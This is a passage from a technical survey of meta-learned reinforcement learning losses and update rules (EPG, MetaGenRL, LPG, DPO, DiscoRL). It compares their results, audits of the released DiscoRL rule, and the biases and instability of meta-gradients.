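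The comparison favours EPG in two ways. Houthooft and colleagues say that they tuned PPO only moderately and that policy gradient methods have trouble when each update uses few samples; in RandomHopper, each update used 64 steps. The learning curves also leave out the billions of steps used to learn the loss. A NIPS reviewer asked how PPO would do with the same total computation, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The result does show that a loss tuned to a family of tasks can make a new agent learn quickly from little experience, which would be worth the computation if many agents had to learn tasks from that family.

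The learned loss's gradient only partly matched PPO's, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the policy's parameters in the same order. In RandomHopper, the learned loss usually changed the policy less per update than an untrained one, but it occasionally made large jumps. In DirectionalHalfCheetah, agents sped up in one direction, and the loss then either strengthened that movement or produced a sudden large update that turned them around.

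DirectionalHopper tests exploration, because an agent cannot know which direction is rewarded until it has tried one. Most PPO agents stopped improving. Agents trained on the learned loss tried hopping both ways, which caused dips in their returns, and eventually hopped in the rewarded direction. As in Zheng and colleagues' Empty Rooms, the outer loop may have learned something narrower than curiosity, since every lifetime had exactly two possible answers and trying both would be enough.

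In a version of GoalAnt that never returned the ant to its starting point after an episode, PPO agents tended to get stuck in positions they could not escape. EPG's ants learned to reach the target repeatedly. The lifetime score makes this possible because a loss that lets the ant get stuck leads to a poor final return, so the outer loop selects against it.

But EPG was not the fastest learner on these tasks. RL², which trains a recurrent policy that learns by updating its memory, solved DirectionalHalfCheetah almost at once. MAML, which learns starting weights that a few policy gradient steps can adapt, reached about the same performance as EPG after 8,000 steps. Both methods carry the policy from one task to the next, whereas EPG starts each policy from random weights. In the longer preprint, Houthooft and colleagues also evolved the starting weights together with the loss. This helped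 most in RandomWalker, which needs little exploration, and much less in GoalAnt. Agents with both often scored lower at first than agents with evolved starting weights and PPO's loss, but higher by the end.

### Where the goal is when the agent sees no reward

The outer loop tunes $\eta$ so that agents trained with the loss earn high reward, and $\eta$ comes to encode information about the task. In RandomHopper, it encodes, among other things, that moving forward is good. In Fetch, the observation gives the target's location, and $\eta$ encodes the rule that the gripper should go there. When only the reward identifies the goal, as in DirectionalHopper, the loss needs the reward as an input.

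Houthooft and colleagues describe the loss as internalising what it means to make progress on a task. They suggest tuning it in simulation, where rewards are easy to compute, and using it on real machines, where rewards are hard to measure, but they did not try this. A NIPS reviewer described the result less generously, as reusing a pretrained module that encodes the reward, and thought the tasks were too simple to show that it would work on a real robot. The two descriptions are compatible, and under either one, changing the reward has no effect on agents that never receive it. A designer who wants hoppers to stop instead of moving forward has to tune the loss again, and cannot easily check what goal the current $\eta$ contains.

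The experiments also do not show that the full loss was necessary. Another reviewer proposed replacing it with a sum of learned rewards at each step, perhaps with a learned discount, and measuring how much performance fell. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether a learned reward tuned at the same scale would have worked as well.

Later methods keep the reward out of the inner loop but give the learned function a smaller role. *NoRML* (2019), short for No-Reward Meta Learning, starts from a policy that already suits the family of tasks and adapts it with a learned advantage function of the state, action and next state. The outer loop still uses the reward. *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts policies with the same kind of function. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), the agent updates only an internal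 estimate of how its environment responds to actions, using a loss on the outcomes it observes. This learned objective becomes useless if the model and the network that encodes outcomes both output the same constant, because the loss is then minimal and its gradient is zero. On tasks with high ambiguity, the outer loss prevents this, because the policy needs an informative estimate to perform well.

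### Differentiating instead of evolving

EPG has to train whole agents to learn anything about $\eta$. Two methods from 2019 use a meta-gradient instead. Both take one policy step, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta$, and apply the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\eta J(\theta') = -\alpha \Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial \eta} \nabla_\theta L_\eta\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J(\theta')$$

This is LIRPG's calculation with a general loss in place of the policy gradient loss. The first factor measures how a change in $\eta$ changes the policy step, and it can be computed exactly. The difficult part is $\nabla_{\theta'} J$, the effect of the new policy on the outer return, because we can't differentiate through an unknown environment.

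In *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) tried two ways to get this factor for their method, ML³. One runs the updated policy in the environment and estimates the policy gradient from the results. The other trains a neural network to predict the environment's next state, then differentiates the predicted result through that network. New agents do not need the prediction network, because what it contributed is already built into the learned loss. Bechtle and colleagues found that updating $\eta$ after every policy step worked better than differentiating through several steps.

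The loss network has two hidden layers of 40 units. It receives the states, the actions, the policy's output and the goal's location, but no reward. On a two-jointed arm reaching for targets and a four-legged robot running to them, new agents reached 80% of task performance with, on average, about a fifth of the samples that PPO needed. As with EPG, that count excludes the experience used to tune the loss.

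ML³ also lets the designer supply information during tuning that new agents will not have. In the hill-climbing task MountainCar, an agent that only reduces its distance to the goal gets stuck. Bechtle and colleagues gave the outer loop intermediate goal positions. Policies trained on the resulting loss reached the top within a few updates, while a standard trajectory planner and policies trained on a loss tuned without those positions failed. The researchers attribute this to better exploration, but a loss that had stored the route up this hill would produce the same result.

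MetaGenRL, the method of Kirsch and colleagues, gets the missing factor from a critic, a network that estimates the Q-value $Q(s,a)$. The policy outputs a single action, and the critic is differentiable, so the outer loop can follow

$$\nabla_\eta\, Q\big(s, \pi_{\theta'}(s)\big)$$

This needs no new trajectories, because the critic can evaluate the updated policy on states that the agent stored earlier. However, $\eta$ is trained to increase the critic's estimate of the return, so any error in the critic passes into the loss. EPG has no critic, and the survey *Combining Evolution and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Policy Search* (2022) notes that its design does not allow one.

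Twenty agents in different environments share one loss, and each contributes a gradient for training it. The loss is a recurrent network that reads an episode backwards, so its output for an action can depend on what followed. Its inputs are the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time step and two value estimates, but not the states. It has 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 for each agent's policy and critic, which limits its capacity to memorise an environment. Because the reward is an input, the goal is not built into $\eta$, and the designer can change it without tuning $\eta$ again.

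Kirsch and colleagues tuned the loss for 12 million steps in total on HalfCheetah and LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task. They then trained new agents for a million steps on these two tasks and on Hopper, which they had not used to tune the loss. DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains the policy directly on the critic's gradient, is the strongest hand-designed baseline.

| Method | HalfCheetah | LunarLander | Hopper (new) |
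|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGenRL | 2,552 | 258 | 2,363 |
| EPG | −701 | −707 | 8 |
| RL² | 2,218 | 283 | 5 |
| PPO | 1,455 | 187 | 1,894 |
| DDPG | 8,315 | 288 | 2,718 |

MetaGenRL beat PPO on all three tasks, including the new one, where RL² failed completely. DDPG did better than MetaGenRL on all three, by a wide margin on HalfCheetah. Transfer depended on the direction. A loss tuned on HalfCheetah and Hopper scored only 18 on LunarLander, far below PPO.

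The EPG scores are weak evidence of how well EPG can perform at its best. Kirsch and colleagues evolved its loss with lifetimes of about 8,200 steps and then ran it for a million, although Houthooft and colleagues had already found that a loss can break down when agents train for longer than it was tuned for. Kirsch and colleagues also gave EPG a billion steps, which is far more than MetaGenRL's 12 million but only about a tenth of what EPG's own settings use for these short lifetimes. The comparison does support the claim that MetaGenRL needs far less experience than EPG.

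MetaGenRL was unstable. Some LunarLander agents made no progress for a long time and then learned quickly, and one never recovered from a poor early policy. Continued tuning on LunarLander made the loss worse for new agents. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that once all 20 agents had become good, the outer loop no longer received information about early learning, and the loss could no longer train new agents. Tuning with fewer than 20 agents was less stable, and applying the loss for five policy steps before using the critic hurt performance. When the loss received no value estimates, new agents made no meaningful progress.

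### What has replaced these methods

Later work has mostly moved away from a freely learned loss network. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares ways of tuning several learned algorithms, each of which learns a different part of the process. Learned Policy Optimisation (2022) keeps PPO and learns only its drift function, which starts close to PPO's own version. The drift function is the term that discourages large policy changes. OPEN (2024) keeps PPO's objective and learns the optimiser, which turns the gradient into parameter changes. Learned Policy Gradient (2020) instead learns an update rule for the policy.

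DiscoRL (2025) also learns an update rule. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), its released rule can match or surpass hand-designed policy gradient objectives on the Atari and Procgen game suites and the survival game Crafter. An earlier DiscoRL rule was learned from about 34 billion steps of experience across 57 Atari games, according to *GREMLIN* (2026). EPG used about 50 billion steps on a single family of reaching tasks.

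*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) also uses evolution, but has language models write and revise complete training programs, each built around a differentiable loss. The outer loop searches over code instead of network weights, so researchers can at least read the loss it selects.

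## Can a complete learning rule be discovered?

MetaGenRL learns how to use value estimates, but a hand-designed algorithm still trains the critic that produces them. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a method meant to learn both what an agent should predict and how it should use the prediction. LPG gives the agent's network an extra output with no assigned meaning, and the outer loop must learn how to use it.

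### An output with no assigned meaning

Under LPG, the agent's network produces a policy and a prediction $y_\theta(s)$ for each state. The prediction consists of 30 positive numbers that add up to 1. The update rule is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Like MetaGenRL's loss, it reads experience backwards, 20 steps at a time. Its input at each step is

$$x_t = \big[\,r_t,\; d_t,\; \gamma,\; \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),\; y_\theta(s_t),\; y_\theta(s_{t+1})\,\big]$$

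where $d_t$ marks the end of an episode. For each step it outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target $\hat y$ for the prediction. The agent then moves its parameters in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat\pi\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient with $\hat\pi$ in place of the return $G_t$, so a positive $\hat\pi$ makes the action more probable. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the second term pulls the prediction towards its target, with strength $\alpha_y$.

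Some familiar algorithms fit this form. If $\hat\pi$ were the return, the first term would be the plain policy gradient. If $y$ encoded a state's value, and $\hat y$ encoded the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the second term would serve as temporal-difference learning, the standard way to train value estimates. But LPG starts from random weights, and the formula does not favour these choices.

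The LSTM receives the probability of the chosen action, but not the state or the action itself. The same rule can therefore train agents with different observations and different numbers of actions, and $\eta$ is less able to memorise a particular environment. Oh and colleagues also cleared the LSTM's memory at the end of each episode, because rules that carried it over generalised less well in early experiments.

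### Credit for an action forty steps ago

At first, $\hat y$ has no effect on what the agent does. It becomes useful only if later updates use $y$ to compute a better $\hat\pi$. One of the training environments is a chain in which the agent's first action decides whether it receives +1 or −1 at the end. If the chain is 40 steps long, the 20 steps that include the first action contain no reward, so they cannot be used to determine whether the action was good.

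The solution takes two stages. First, the rule has to use the last 20 steps of an episode to give the states that lead to +1 a distinctive prediction. In a later episode, that prediction appears at the end of the first 20 steps, and the LSTM can bootstrap from it by carrying it back to the first action and raising that action's $\hat\pi$. Neither stage is useful without the other, so the outer loop gets little guidance until both have started to form.

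The outer objective is the return $G$ of the policy $\pi_{\theta_N}$ that the agent has after its last update. The meta-gradient is

$$\Delta\eta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\eta \log \pi_{\theta_N}(a \mid s)\, G\big]$$

where $\eta$ affects $\theta_N$ through the updates. To save memory, Oh and colleagues differentiate through only five updates at a time, which is 100 steps in environments whose episodes can last 2,000. They ran 960 lifetimes in parallel on 15 small environments, made up of grid worlds and chains, for about 10 billion steps in total. A2C served as the outer algorithm. Its value function reduced the noise in the meta-gradient, but the learned rule had no access to it.

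This needed a good deal of hand-made support. Oh and colleagues added bonuses to the outer objective for keeping the policy and the prediction random, and penalties for large $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$. They restarted any lifetime in which the policy became completely deterministic. If the learning rate is too high for one environment, $\hat\pi$ needs to be smaller there, and the meta-gradients from different environments then conflict. They therefore used a simple trial-and-error algorithm to choose the learning rate and $\alpha_y$ separately for each environment. Training tended to become very unstable when they removed the bonus for random predictions, the size penalties or the automatic choice of rates.

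### What the prediction came to hold

New agents trained with LPG beat A2C agents on most of the 15 environments, so the outer loop had found a better rule than its own algorithm, at least on the tasks the rule was tuned for. Oh and colleagues also tested LPG-V, a version that learned only $\hat\pi$ and used a value function trained in the standard way. LPG-V was stable even without the bonuses and penalties. But it did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than A2C, which shows that LPG's gain came from learning what to predict.

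To find out what the prediction represented, Oh and colleagues held a policy fixed in a new grid world and let LPG update only the prediction. Some of the prediction's 30 numbers became large around positive rewards, and the large numbers then spread to neighbouring states, as value estimates do.

They then trained a small network to estimate each state's true value from $y$, and tested it on unseen grid worlds. At 0.995, the discount factor LPG had run with, the network was almost as accurate as value estimates from TD(λ), a standard form of temporal-difference learning. It could also recover values at lower discount factors, down to 0.9, which a network given only the TD(λ) estimate could not do. A state's value at a discount factor of 0.995 doesn't determine its value at 0.9. For example, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away and an immediate reward of 0.61 have the same value at 0.995,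 but at 0.9 the distant reward is worth almost nothing. The prediction $y$ appears to hold values for several horizons. The regression shows only that the information is present, though, and LPG might not use all of it.

Temporal-difference learning provably converges when the agent stores a separate value for each state, but a learned rule tuned only for performance has no such guarantee, and its predictions could cycle or diverge. Oh and colleagues started pairs of predictions from different random values in 128 grid worlds. LPG's updates brought each pair to almost the same values, which is good evidence of convergence in small worlds but not a proof.

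### Searching only among rules with a guarantee

Lu, Kuba and colleagues, in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), gave up most of LPG's freedom in exchange for a proof. They kept PPO's value network and data collection and learned one function inside a family of algorithms that provably converge. The family comes from *Mirror Learning* (2022), a theoretical framework that includes PPO as a special case. Each new policy is the one that maximises

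$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\pi_k}(\pi \mid s)\big]$$

within some neighbourhood of the current policy $\pi_k$. The advantage $A_{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the current policy's average in that state. The drift $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the current policy. It must never be negative, and it must have a value and a gradient of zero at the current policy.

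The proof uses these conditions in different steps. The current policy scores zero because its average advantage over itself and its drift penalty are both zero. Since the penalty cannot be negative, any policy that scores higher must have a positive average advantage. Because the penalty's gradient is zero at the current policy, the penalty is negligible for very small changes and cannot cancel the benefit of a small step in a good direction. The process therefore stops only at the optimal policy, where no such direction is left.

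The guarantee applies to exact maximisation with exact advantages, while real agents take a few gradient steps on noisy estimates. It also does not help to choose among members of the family, since a drift that is zero everywhere meets the conditions, as does PPO's.

Lu and colleagues made the drift a small neural network $f(r, A)$, where $r$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Every input to the network contains a factor of $1 - r$ or $\log r$, so all the inputs are zero when $r = 1$. The network has no constant terms, and its last layer subtracts a tiny number and replaces anything negative with zero. As a result, the conditions hold for every value of $\eta$, so the outer loop can only produce rules within the family.

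Evolution strategies tuned $\eta$ to maximise the return of the finished policy. Lu and colleagues started with a drift close to PPO's and tuned it on a single simulated body, Ant, for about 700 rounds with 32 candidates each. They called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). They also tuned a drift from scratch on several bodies, using 350 accelerator chips compared with four for LPO. This version partly rediscovered PPO's clipping but performed much worse than LPO. Two days of tuning improved PPO when the search started close to it, but did not produce a replacement from scratch.

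### A formula read off a network

The learned drift depends on only two quantities, so Lu and colleagues could plot how it changed the agent's updates. They found two consistent patterns and wrote a formula that reproduces them:

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}\big((r-1)A - 2\tanh((r-1)A/2)\big) & A \ge 0 \\ \text{ReLU}\big(A\log r - 0.6\tanh(A\log r/0.6)\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. PPO with this drift is called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). The derivative of $rA - f(r,A)$ with respect to $r$ shows the drift's effect most clearly, because it is the push that the action's probability receives. The table compares this push with PPO's for an action whose advantage is one standard deviation above or below average, with PPO's clipping range set to 0.2.

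| New probability ÷ old | Good action, PPO | Good action, DPO | Bad action, PPO | Bad action, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.34 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.79 | −1 | −1 |

When an action looks bad, PPO stops lowering the action's probability once it has fallen by a fifth. DPO keeps lowering it for longer, then starts raising it again at about 56% of the old probability in this example. Lu and colleagues call this reversal rollback. It keeps the agent from giving up on an action that looks poor now but may turn out well.

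They call the other pattern cautious optimism. For a good action, DPO's push fades gradually as the probability rises, and faster for larger advantages. When the probability has doubled, an action with an advantage of 3 receives a push of 0.54, less than the 0.79 for an action with an advantage of 1. This makes sense because very large advantages may come from errors in the value network. But for ordinary advantages, DPO is less cautious than PPO, which gives no push once the probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value.

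On Ant, policies trained with LPO or DPO stayed more random than PPO's throughout training, although neither method gives the agent a bonus for randomness. DPO matched LPO, and both beat PPO in most of the simulated environments Lu and colleagues tried. The learned drift also had sharp spikes near $r = 1$. Adding them to the formula did not help, so Lu and colleagues treat them as side effects of the network's design. The formula keeps the useful part of the network and can run without it. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* that the learned drift may fit details of one PPO implementation, whose programmers had optimised it for speed rather than for learning from little experience.

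### DiscoRL's agents and its meta-network

DiscoRL returns to LPG's more open design at a much larger scale. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their paper in *Nature*, describe a neural network, the meta-network, that defines how a whole population of agents learns. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) lists what each agent's network produces:

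| Output | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi(s)$ | State | The policy |
| $y(s)$ | State | Left to the outer loop |
| $z(s,a)$ | State and action | Left to the outer loop |
| $q(s,a)$ | State and action | Expected return |
| $p(s,a)$ | State and action | An auxiliary prediction of the policy |

As in LPG, an LSTM reads a short stretch of experience backwards, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and the episode endings. It then produces targets for the policy and for both open-ended predictions, and the agent minimises

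$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta) + D(\hat y, y_\theta) + D(\hat z, z_\theta) + L_{\text{aux}}\big]$$

where $D$ is a distance of the KL type. The policy target $\hat\pi$ is now a full set of action probabilities, whereas LPG's was a single number for the action taken. The last term trains $q$ and $p$ on targets that the designers chose. DiscoRL therefore keeps a conventional value estimate alongside the predictions it invents, while LPG's agents had none.

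According to the *Nature* paper, learning targets is strictly more general than learning a single loss. Suppose a temporal-difference learning agent passes through state 1 and then state 2, and receives a reward $r$ at the end. The update moves the value estimate $v_1$ by $\gamma v_2 - v_1$ and $v_2$ by $r - v_2$. If both moves came from the gradient of one loss, the derivative of the first move with respect to $v_2$ would have to equal the derivative of the second with respect to $v_1$. These derivatives are $\gamma$ and 0, so no such loss exists. A designer can get around this by treating $v_2$ as a constant in the first move, but this fixes by hand how the agent bootstraps. If the agent learns targets instead, the outer loop can learn how to bootstrap.

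The meta-network also has a second recurrent network, which LPG lacks. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes it as having 128 units and a memory that lasts for the agent's whole lifetime and changes with every update. The rule can therefore respond to how learning has gone so far, as well as to the latest experience.

### Training the rule on a population

Each agent plays its own game, and all agents learn with the same meta-network. The outer loop uses the same kind of meta-gradient as LIRPG, but the path from $\eta$ to $\theta$ now includes many updates to the agent's predictions as well as its policy. The project page lists several techniques for fitting this computation into memory. According to *GREMLIN*, an agent's lifetime lasted 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps. Mixing lifetimes should keep some agents near the start of learning at any moment, which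 may avoid the decline that Kirsch and colleagues saw in MetaGenRL's loss.

| | LPG | LPO | Disco57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule outputs | A weight for each action and a target for one prediction | A penalty for changing an action's probability | Targets for the policy and two predictions |
| Value estimates | None | Hand-designed | Hand-designed, alongside the learned predictions |
| How the outer loop gets its gradient | Through five updates | Evolution strategies | Through a window of updates |
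| What it was tuned on | 15 small environments | One simulated body | 57 Atari games |
| Hardware | 16 TPU cores for 24 hours | 4 GPUs for 2 days | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours |

Oh and colleagues discovered the rule Disco57 using 128 agents on 57 Atari games. Its best version appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equal to three ordinary training runs of 200 million steps. Discovering it took about three times as many steps in total as LPG but 170 times as many core-hours on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, presumably because the agents learned from images and had much larger networks. For a later rule, Disco103, they added the ProcGen and DMLab-30 environments and used 206 agents on 2,048 cores for 60 hours. They released its weights and the code.

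DiscoRL learns how the policy and the new predictions should change, but people designed the agent's outputs, the form of the loss, the targets for $q$ and $p$, and the outer algorithm. "Complete" is therefore too strong a word for the rule.

### The score on 57 Atari games

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* reports that Disco57 had an interquartile mean of 13.86 on the Atari games, the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, which would put the typical result at nearly 14 times the human level. According to the notes, this score beat that of every earlier published hand-designed rule, including MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, and Disco57 took less running time than MuZero.

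The outer loop tuned the rule on the same 57 games. The agents started from random weights, so the rule did not give them a finished policy, and the meta-network does not receive the screen images. But the rule could still have adapted to the reward sizes, episode lengths and kinds of difficulty common in these games. The hand-designed competitors have a weaker form of this advantage, because researchers have been developing algorithms on Atari for years. The score is good evidence that an outer loop can tune a rule to a large and varied set of tasks better than people have. Disco57 also performed well in environments outside the set, which is better evidence that the rule is generally useful.

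An interquartile mean can also hide failures. Because it drops the lowest quarter of scores, a rule could fail completely on up to a quarter of the games without those failures counting. It also drops the highest quarter, which keeps a few games with enormous scores from dominating the average.

### What DiscoRL's predictions encode

Oh and colleagues say that the new predictions identify important features of upcoming events over moderate time-scales, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the policy, which is in effect how undecided the agent will be.

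*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* summarises the evidence for this view. The predictions often spiked shortly before salient events such as a large reward, and they contained information about the policy's future entropy. The parts of the screen that influenced the new predictions differed from those that influenced the policy and the value estimate. When the researchers perturbed the predictions for later steps, the targets for earlier steps changed strongly.

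Some of these tests are more informative than others. An ordinary value estimate also rises before a large reward, because value is expected future reward, so the spikes alone would not show that the outer loop had discovered anything new. Future entropy is a better candidate, since a value function does not need to represent it. But a prediction made of hundreds of numbers can contain information that the rule never uses. The disturbance test checks use directly. It shows that the meta-network builds its targets partly from later predictions, so the discovered rule uses a form of bootstrapping, as LPG's does. It does not show which of the encoded quantities make the agents learn better.

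All of this concerns Disco57. Luo points out that the original analysis of the predictions did not cover Disco103, the rule other researchers can download and use.

### Experiments on the released rule

Luo's audit of Disco103 examined the lifetime memory. The main test used Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Luo multiplied the rewards by each of seven constants, from one thousandth to one thousand, and trained new agents at each scale. With the memory working normally, the agents reached at least 80% of the way from random to perfect play at every scale. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, they did so only at scales of 1 and above. So the memory helps the rule work with very small rewards, at least in this game. In a simplified version of Breakout, agents did equally well on this measure with and without it.

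A memory that suits one task can be harmful in another. Luo took the memory of an agent trained on rewards multiplied by 1,000 and gave it to a new agent whose rewards were multiplied by 0.001. The new agent scored 0.53, where 1 is perfect play, when the memory could change as usual, and 0.02 when Luo restored the original memory after every update. With a memory from an agent trained on the same small rewards, the new agent scored 0.90 when the memory could change and 0.93 when it was restored.

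In another experiment, Luo reversed the effect of the actions halfway through training on Catch. Disco103 agents recovered much faster than agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a network to estimate Q-values. But DQN stored up to 100,000 past steps and kept learning from them, including steps from before the reversal. When Luo cut DQN's store to the size of Disco103's, DQN recovered slightly faster than Disco103. When DQN discarded its old experience at the reversal, it recovered faster still. Disco103's apparent advantage came from having less outdated data rather than from the rule itself.

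Luo also ran Disco103 on the full version of the Atari game Pong, which was among the games used to discover the rule. All 30 runs stayed close to the worst possible score. After a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network produced only zeros on a set of test images, so later layers received no information about them. Luo attributes the failure to the configuration rather than the rule. That is plausible, because a million steps is very few for Atari and Luo used a new implementation, although its calculations closely matched the original's. The failure does show that reproducing the rule's published performance requires a suitable agent as well as the downloaded rule.

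In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li trained Disco103 agents alongside teammates that were also learning. They report that one of the agent's auxiliary predictions came close to maximum entropy, and so carried almost no information, yet helped keep the policy from collapsing. If so, an output meant as a prediction was useful mainly as a source of randomness. The entropy they give, 8.485 nats, is hard to interpret because the maximum for a prediction over 600 categories is about 6.40 nats.

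### Rediscovering a rule on a small budget

Few researchers can repeat a search on 1,024 TPU cores. Gaspard, an independent researcher, reran the discovery procedure in *GREMLIN* with about 616 GPU-hours. The games were random neural networks: one network determined how the state changed after each action, and others set the rewards. Gaspard kept only games on which an existing algorithm, Double DQN, could learn to beat simple fixed patterns of action, and chose 16 of them. Thirty-two agents with small networks shared one rule, which started from random weights. The run took 225 million steps, about 150 times fewer than Disco57.

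Gaspard then froze the rule and trained new agents with it on the same 16 games. Agents trained with the initial random rule did no better than random play. Agents trained with the discovered rule closed between 88% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN, depending on the group of games, but DQN scored higher on all 16. On nine of the games, the new rule had a higher average score than Disco103, which was discovered without such games.

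The result supports the narrower claim that the procedure can turn a useless rule into a useful one with modest resources. It does not show whether the rule would outperform DQN with more computation. Gaspard ran the discovery only once, and DQN may have had an advantage because a closely related algorithm was used to select the games. Gaspard also did not compare ways of selecting or designing the games, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the short search from that of the narrow set of games.

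## How reliable are the gradients that tune rewards and rules?

An agent's lifetime can contain thousands of updates, but LPG's outer loop differentiates through five at a time and LIRPG's through one. Shortcuts like these affect how fast the outer loop improves a reward or rule, and can also change which one it ends up with.

### Why the exact meta-gradient is out of reach

Let $D_i$ be the experience the agent gathered with $\theta_i$, and let $f_i$ be the update it made from that experience. Applying Xu and colleagues' recursion to $N$ updates, with the experience treated as fixed, gives

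$$\frac{d\theta_N}{d\eta} = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \Big(I + \frac{\partial f_{N-1}}{\partial\theta}\Big)\cdots\Big(I + \frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial\theta}\Big)\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \eta}$$

Each term takes the direct effect of $\eta$ on one update and carries it through all the later updates, which contribute one matrix each.

To compute the gradient backwards from the final return, the program needs the agent's parameters at every update. For a network with 10 million parameters and an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each, storing both the parameters and the averages takes 120 megabytes per update, or 1.2 terabytes for 10,000 updates. The program can recompute some of these numbers instead of storing them, but that takes more time.

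More memory would not solve the problem, because the product of matrices is unstable. If each update stretches a small difference in the parameters by 1%, 1,000 updates multiply it by about 21,000, and if each update shrinks it by 1%, almost none of it is left.

Truncating the gradient keeps only the terms from a few recent updates. Most methods also treat the agent's experience as fixed data, although $\eta$ influenced the policy that gathered it. Evolution strategies that score whole lifetimes avoid both approximations, but their gradient estimates are noisy.

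### What a short window leaves out

Suppose a change to $\eta$ lowers the outer return by 1 after the next update and raises it by 10 three updates later. With a window of one to three updates, the outer loop measures only the −1 and rejects the change. A window of four or more updates includes both effects, for a total of +9. Collecting more data with a shorter window does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of −1.

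The window has to be even longer if the rule makes the same change at every update, because a change made late in the window does its harm before the window ends and brings its benefit afterward.

| Updates in the window | Change made once | Change made at every update, average effect of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | +9 | +1.5 |
| 10 | +9 | +6 |
| 30 | +9 | +8 |

Exploration typically lowers reward at first and raises it later, as with the untried object in Random ABC. A short window also lets the outer loop raise its measured score without producing better agents.

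*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. The outer loop tuned only the learning rate and the momentum, which sets how much of the previous step the optimiser repeats. The first test used a mathematical model of training with noisy gradients and a bowl-shaped loss that was steep in some of its 1,000 directions and shallow in others. A schedule that minimised the loss after each single step ended with an expected loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule tuned for the loss after all 250 steps.

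With a high learning rate, noise keeps the parameters bouncing in the steep directions. Lowering the rate stops this and immediately reduces the loss, but it also nearly stops progress in the shallow directions. The short-sighted schedule therefore lowered the rate very early, while the best schedule kept it high for about 50 steps. The bias arises only when there is both noise and uneven steepness. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise, the short-sighted schedule matched the best one.

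They then trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and tuned its learning-rate schedule for horizons of 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 gave a training loss more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000. Classification errors differed less drastically. In another test, the outer loop adjusted the learning rate during training using a five-step lookahead, and soon cut the rate so far that learning almost stopped.

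Wu and colleagues used unbiased gradients and gave the outer loop ample computation, so the short horizon itself caused the failures. They did not test reinforcement learning. Its gradients are also noisy, so a similar bias is likely, but these experiments do not show how large it would be.

### When learning is chaotic

Longer windows reduce this bias, but they can make the gradient too noisy to be useful. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) studied differentiation through long chains of repeated steps. Their first example was the simulated four-legged Ant, whose loss they differentiated through the physics simulator. The loss varied smoothly with the policy's parameters in short simulations and erratically in long ones. Averaging over random seeds smoothed the loss, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

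Metz and colleagues found the same problem when they differentiated through learning. They used a small neural network as the optimiser for another network, which learned to recognise digits, and computed the gradient with respect to the optimiser's weights. At some settings of those weights the gradient's variance grew modestly with the number of updates, and at others it exploded. They chose the plotted example from ten candidates to show the instability clearly, and many other directions they tried in weight space were smooth. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

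One of their illustrations explains how evolution strategies can be less noisy than an exact derivative. The loss is

$$\ell(x) = 0.1\sin(xw/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1$$

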